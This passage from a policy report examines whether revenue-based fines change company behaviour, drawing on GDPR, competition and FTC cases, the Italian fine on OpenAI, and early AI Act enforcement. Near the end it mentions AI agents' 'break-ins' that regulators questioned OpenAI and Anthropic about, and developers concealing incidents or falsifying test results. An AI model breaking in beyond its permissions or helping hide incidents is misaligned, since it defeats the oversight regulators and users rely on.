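| US agency fine that the agency can collect | The agency, which *Jarkesy* forbids at least for claims like fraud | Soon after the agency's order |
| US agency order like the FCC's | A jury, if the Justice Department sues | After losing the trial |
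| Agency lawsuit in federal court | A jury, if either side asks for one | After losing the trial |
| State lawsuit in a state court | A judge or jury, depending on state law | After losing the trial |

A federal lawsuit removes most of the Seventh Amendment problem. The jury decides whether Developer A broke the law, and under *Tull* (1987) a judge can then set the penalty. It is less clear who should decide the facts that determine the maximum penalty, such as annual revenue or the number of days a violation lasted. In criminal cases, the Supreme Court requires a jury to find any fact that raises the maximum fine. It hasn't extended that rule to civil penalties, but a careful judge might ask the jury to find those facts anyway.

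The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind state courts. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under its Unfair Competition Law, the statute behind the suit against OpenAI.

A disproportionate fine is unlawful even when a court imposes it. A $1.8 billion penalty for an honest 30-day delay would face the same Eighth Amendment challenge after a jury trial as after an agency order. But a trial would produce a better record, because the government would have to present evidence of what the developer knew and what the delay put at risk, and a judge would have to explain why that justified the amount. The CNPD lost its fine because it had left out this kind of analysis.

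The agency might wait years for a verdict. If it had to rely on the Justice Department's lawyers, they could also decline to bring the case, but Congress could avoid that dependence by letting the agency file its own suits. Delay matters much less for a fine than for an order to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic's option therefore allows provisional remedies when a catastrophe is imminent, so an agency could restrict the model at once and leave the fine for the trial.

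## Whether revenue-indexed fines have changed company behaviour

European regulators have fined technology companies under revenue-based caps for more than twenty years. Most of these fines were a small fraction of the cap, and companies have so far paid very little of the largest privacy fines. Companies often changed their conduct, but usually where the regulator had also ordered them to, and few studies can separate the effect of the fine from that of the order.

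### Fines imposed and fines paid

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts GDPR fines at about €7.1 billion from May 2018 to January 2026, including roughly €1.2 billion in the latest year. Excluding Amazon's €746 million fine, which a court annulled in March, the total is about €6.4 billion.

A few companies account for most of the total amount fined. Surfshark (2026) lists the four largest fines of 2025, which came to just over €1 billion. Two were against Google, one against TikTok and one against the fashion retailer Shein.

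Ireland has imposed more in fines than any other country, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The *Fines* page of Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, showed that it had imposed €4.04 billion by April 2026 and collected about €20 million, or half a percent. Of 13 fines on large technology companies, the regulator had collected two, €17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter. Appeals were holding up the other 11, worth €4.02 billion. Smaller organisations had mostly paid, including a credit union fined €5,000.

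Irish law bars the regulator from collecting a fine during an appeal, so these companies aren't refusing to pay as Clearview AI has. The regulator considers none of the fines uncollectable, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that in TikTok's appeal, Ireland's High Court upheld the findings against the company in June 2026 but left the amount of its €530 million fine for a later judgment.

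Delay still makes a fine cheaper. WhatsApp has been appealing a €225 million fine since 2021. If it pays in 2027, owes no interest and could have earned 10% a year on the money, the fine will have cost it the same as paying €127 million in 2021.

### Fines as shares of revenue

The table lists some of the largest EU fines on technology companies. Each percentage is the fine as a share of the group's worldwide revenue in the year before the decision, converted at that year's average exchange rate. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is private, so its figure relies on press estimates. The fine on X is missing because the Commission removed the revenue figure from its published decision.

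| Company and subject | Year | Fine | Share of revenue | Share of the cap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Android (competition) | 2018 | €4.34 billion | 4.4% | 44% | Cut to €4.125 billion, then upheld |
| Google, advertising technology (competition) | 2025 | €2.95 billion | 0.9% | 9% | Appealed |
| Google, shopping search (competition) | 2017 | €2.42 billion | 3.0% | 30% | Upheld |
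| Apple, music apps (competition) | 2024 | €1.8 billion | 0.5% | 5% | Appealed |
| Meta, data transfers (GDPR) | 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% | Appealed |
| Amazon, advertising (GDPR) | 2021 | €746 million | 0.2% | 6% | Annulled |
| TikTok, data transfers (GDPR) | 2025 | €530 million | 0.4% | 9% | Amount undecided |
| Apple, app store (Digital Markets Act) | 2025 | €500 million | 0.14% | 1.4% | Appealed |
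| Google, search ranking (Digital Markets Act) | 2026 | €460 million | 0.13% | 1.3% | No ruling yet |
| Google, app store (Digital Markets Act) | 2026 | €430 million | 0.12% | 1.2% | No ruling yet |
| Meta, advertising consent (Digital Markets Act) | 2025 | €200 million | 0.13% | 1.3% | Appealed |

The Digital Markets Act has a higher cap than the GDPR, but it has produced the lowest fines relative to revenue. At 0.13% of revenue, Developer A would pay $78 million, about a fifth of the $400 million it gained in the earlier example by withholding its safety report. That fine wouldn't deter it even if the regulator caught every breach.

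The Commission may have kept these fines low on purpose. European Business Magazine's *The EU Is Preparing a Nine-Figure Blow to Google* (2026) reported that, before the July 2026 decisions against Google, a Commission spokesman said it was more interested in "future compliance solutions" than in fining the company. Google's repeated fines have also been small for a company of its size. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts its EU competition penalties at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, which is about eleven days of 2025 revenue for Google's parent, Alphabet.

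The 10% cap rarely limits fines on large companies and matters more to smaller, specialised cartel members. In the Commission's running statistics on cartel fines since 2006, more than half came to less than 1% of the company's worldwide turnover, and fewer than one in ten fell between 9% and 10%. Those are final amounts, after any discount for cooperation, so the cap probably affected somewhat more cases than the ones in that top band.

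### Share prices

Economists often use event studies to measure how much a penalty hurts a company. They use the wider market's movements to predict what the company's share price would have been without the penalty announcement, and treat the difference between the predicted and actual prices as the announcement's effect.

In *The Impact of European Antitrust Policy* (2016), Andrea Günster and Mathijs van Dijk studied 253 companies in 118 EU competition cases from 1974 to 2004. Share prices fell by close to 5% around a surprise inspection and by about 2% around the final decision, and rose by up to 4% after a successful appeal. The larger drop came years before the fine, though investors were presumably already allowing for one.

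In *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* (2007), Gregor Langus and Massimo Motta estimated that an EU antitrust case cost a company roughly 3% to 6% of its market value, and that the fine explained only a small part of this. They attributed most of the loss to investors expecting lower profits once the illegal conduct stopped. This suggests that an effective order to stop costs a company more than the fine, at least when the illegal conduct is very profitable.

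Adrian Ford and colleagues examined 25 announcements of privacy fines in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (2021). They found that share prices fell by an average of about 1% within three days, and that in almost every case the lost market value was far larger than the fine. If that result is right, the publicity can make even a small fine costly. But 25 announcements is a very small sample, and other news can easily move a share price by 1% in three days.

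Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% when news broke in July 2019 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would fine the company about $5 billion. The rise added about twice the fine to Facebook's value. Facebook had already warned investors in April to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, and they may have been relieved that the terms didn't affect its advertising business.

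### Data practices after the GDPR

The best evidence on data practices comes from the GDPR's introduction, when companies faced possible fines but regulators had imposed almost none. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the total had recovered, and only the use of advertising suppliers, which regulators were examining most closely, was still lower.

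That pattern fits Becker's formula, since companies may have feared quick punishment in May 2018 and relaxed when none came. But the rebound could have other explanations. For example, some websites may have removed suppliers as a precaution and restored them after checking their contracts.

Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), which used records from a cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies were storing 26% less data than comparable American ones and doing 15% less data processing. The law evidently made data more expensive to hold. Whether it improved people's privacy is less clear, since a company can delete old files and still misuse the rest.

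Filippo Lancieri reviewed 26 studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law in *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (2022) and reported that none found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. Many of those studies covered only the first years of the GDPR, before most of the large fines.

In France, a fine and an order led Google to correct one cookie screen but did not make it reliably careful about cookies. At the end of 2021 the privacy regulator CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing tracking cookies took more clicks than accepting them. It gave them three months to fix this or pay €100,000 a day. In April 2022 Google began adding a one-click "reject all" button across Europe. In September 2025 CNIL fined Google another €325 million, partly for steering people towards advertising cookies when they created an account.

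### Repeat offending by cartel members

Cartel cases provide the longest record of how companies behave under a revenue-based cap on fines, but researchers disagree about how often companies reoffend. John Connor's *Recidivism Revealed* (2010) counted almost 400 companies that had taken part in more than one international cartel between 1990 and 2009, about 18% of all participants. In *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011), Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett of the US Justice Department replied that they knew of no company sentenced in the United States since mid-1999 that had later joined another cartel.

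Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Connor's count includes companies that ran several cartels at once before any authority had punished them, and a fine can't deter conduct that came before it. Werden and colleagues counted only new cartels formed after a sentence, but an undiscovered cartel wouldn't appear in their figures. American penalties also differ in kind because courts there send executives to prison.

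The fines may have been too small. In *Fines Against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011), Emmanuel Combe and Constance Monnier estimated the profits from 64 cartels that the Commission had punished. The fine was smaller than the illegal gain in about half the cases, even before accounting for undetected cartels.

Managers don't rank fines highly either. In a 2007 survey by Deloitte for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, about 200 companies ranked five possible deterrents to breaking competition law. Fines could already reach 10% of turnover, but they came fourth, behind criminal penalties, disqualification of directors and bad publicity, and ahead of only private damages claims. Companies have some reason to understate their concern about fines to a regulator, but they would presumably understate their concern about criminal penalties too.

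### Fines, orders, publicity and lawsuits

Studies of American pollution and workplace-safety rules better isolate the effect of a fine, although those fines are fixed in dollars. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied more than 200 large pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). One additional fine reduced water-pollution violations statewide by about two thirds in the following year, apparently because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Penalties that involved no money had no detectable effect.

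In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson measured the effect of publicity separately from the effect of the fine. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, issued press releases only when a penalty exceeded about $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below that threshold owed nearly the same amount, so Johnson could attribute any later difference in violations to the press release. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

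The details of an order can also matter more than the fine. Russia and the EU both found that Google had unfairly favoured its own search engine on Android phones. Russia fined it the equivalent of several million dollars, and the EU €4.34 billion. Both remedies led to a screen on which users could choose a search engine. Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo compared the results in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (2023). Google's share of searches fell by roughly ten percentage points or more in Russia, but by less than one point in Europe, despite the much larger fine there. Russia had a strong local rival, Yandex, which probably explains much of the gap.

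Companies sometimes change their conduct before they are fined. On 21 September 2026, after an inquiry that began in 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data between May 2018 and February 2020. By then, Google had made several changes to how it used people's data, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). It had also paid $391.5 million in 2022 to settle location-tracking claims by 40 American states, and had promised them clearer disclosures. The Irish inquiry, the American claims and the bad press may each have contributed to Google's changes. The fine came too late to have caused them, though Google may have acted partly because it expected one.

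### Apple and Meta after the 2025 fines

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying a subscription and accepting personalised advertising. Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalty payments.

Apple changed its European rules on the last day allowed, and it also appealed. The new rules let developers link to offers outside the App Store, but Apple introduced new fees on the resulting sales. Critics such as Epic Games accused it of complying in bad faith.

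Meta changed its advertising model in November 2024, five months before the decision, by offering a free version with less personalised advertising. The fine covered only the period before that change. The Commission wasn't satisfied with the new version and warned Meta that it could face daily penalties. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give European users a clearer choice from January 2026.

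The daily payments were a larger threat than the original fines. At the maximum of 5% of average daily turnover, Apple would have owed about €49 million a day and Meta about €21 million, so the payments would have exceeded each company's original fine in around ten days. The timing of Apple's changes suggests it was responding to the deadline. More than a year passed between Meta's fined conduct and an offer the Commission accepted, which is a long time for a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

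The 2026 decisions against Google followed the same pattern. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced two fines, and Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reported that Google also had 60 days to change how it ranks rivals in Search and runs its app store.

### Facebook after the $5 billion penalty

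The FTC's $5 billion penalty on Facebook in 2019 is the closest American example to a large percentage fine, although the agency negotiated the amount and no statute tied it to revenue. Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order on user privacy, and that order had not included a fine. The 2019 penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the percentage in Article 101 of the AI Act.

The settlement also imposed a 20-year order requiring Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review new products for privacy risks before launch, and submit to an outside assessor. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter and risked personal penalties for certifying falsely.

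The company changed a lot internally. By early 2025 it said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, more than the $5 billion fine. The order required most of this work, so the fine alone might have produced much less of it. Google and Apple also increased their privacy spending in those years, partly because of the GDPR, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

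The results are disputed. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the assessor had found serious gaps in the programme and that Facebook had misled parents about who could contact their children through its Messenger Kids app. It proposed banning the company from making money from data on under-18s. Meta called this a political stunt. Some of the alleged conduct predated the 2019 settlement, so the allegations aren't clear evidence that the penalty failed.

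### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, first acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after publishing more information about its use of data, adding an age check, and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training.

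In December 2024, 20 months after blocking ChatGPT, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training the chatbot on personal data without an adequate legal basis, giving users too little information, failing to report a data breach and checking ages poorly. The fine was three quarters of €20 million, the GDPR's fixed alternative to its revenue-based cap. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

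A court in Rome suspended OpenAI's fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The ruling can be appealed only to Italy's highest court, on points of law. OpenAI had changed its product in 2023 because of an order that preceded the fine, and the fine has so far cost it little beyond legal fees.

Orders that restrict an AI service can also disrupt its users' work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, where ChatGPT was blocked, and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading the block increased.

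The Irish regulator has obtained changes to AI products without fining companies or blocking the products. McCann FitzGerald reports that it reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment for ChatGPT Agent and got the company to explain more to users before the European launch in July 2025. Meta and LinkedIn added protections for under-18s when they used Europeans' data to train AI models. The possibility of a 4% fine may have helped the regulator get these changes, but the public record doesn't show how much.

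### The first months of AI Act enforcement

The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August 2026, and the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

Accounts differ on what the Commission asked. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August) reports that the 30-odd requests were about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about security. Those questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. AFP quotes a Commission spokesman as saying the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright.

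The Commission had issued no Article 101 fine by early December, which is unsurprising because it took 13 months to fine Apple and Meta after opening its Digital Markets Act investigations into them, and an information request comes before an investigation. Euractiv reports that a company that ignored a first request would receive a second before it risked a fine for not answering.

In the meantime, officials have stressed their other powers. On 11 September the same spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

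The AI Act's timetable gives researchers an unusual chance to measure whether companies comply more once they can be fined. For a year, providers of new models had to publish a summary of their training data, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so. Euractiv notes that many published only sketchy information, or none, before enforcement began. If summaries for new models improve noticeably in 2027, enforcement will be a likely reason, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of the threat of fines from that of the information requests, which began in the same month as the power to fine.

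### Rare and hidden breaches

Evidence from violations that are easy to see, like a missing summary or a paper mill polluting a river, supports using fines to enforce the visible duties in Anthropic's proposal, such as publishing a safety framework. It gives much weaker support for using fines to deter companies from concealing an incident or falsifying a test result.

Counting discovered breaches will not soon show whether fines work. Suppose that the 12 developers with the most powerful models each commit one serious hidden breach every five years, or 2.4 a year between them, and that regulators discover a quarter. Regulators would then find 0.6 a year on average. If breaches occur independently, the chance of finding none in a given year is 55% if fines have no effect and 74% if they halve the number of breaches. A year without a discovered breach is therefore almost no evidence that fines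 work. Five such years in a row would be better evidence, with a 5% chance if fines have no effect and a 22% chance if they halve the number, but models and laws would have changed a great deal by then.

Better detection can also hide a fall in breaches. The AI Office is hiring 38 more people to monitor companies, according to Fortune (2026), and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. If these measures double the share of breaches that officials discover while fines halve the true number, officials will still find 0.6 a year.

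Officials currently depend heavily on voluntary disclosures, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic made about their agents' break-ins. A large fine for the underlying failure could make other developers less willing to report incidents, unless the penalty for hiding one is much higher. None of the studies of cartel or privacy fines measures that risk for AI labs.

Random checks would produce better evidence. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had inspected at random with 409 similar ones it hadn't inspected, and found 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected ones. There are too few frontier developers for a comparison like that, but the AI Office could choose at random which model releases to examine closely. If it checked 40 releases and found serious omissions in eight, it could estimate that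 about a fifth of all releases had them, whether or not anyone had complained. Repeating the checks after the first large fine would show whether the rate had fallen, though a sample of 40 could reveal only a big change.
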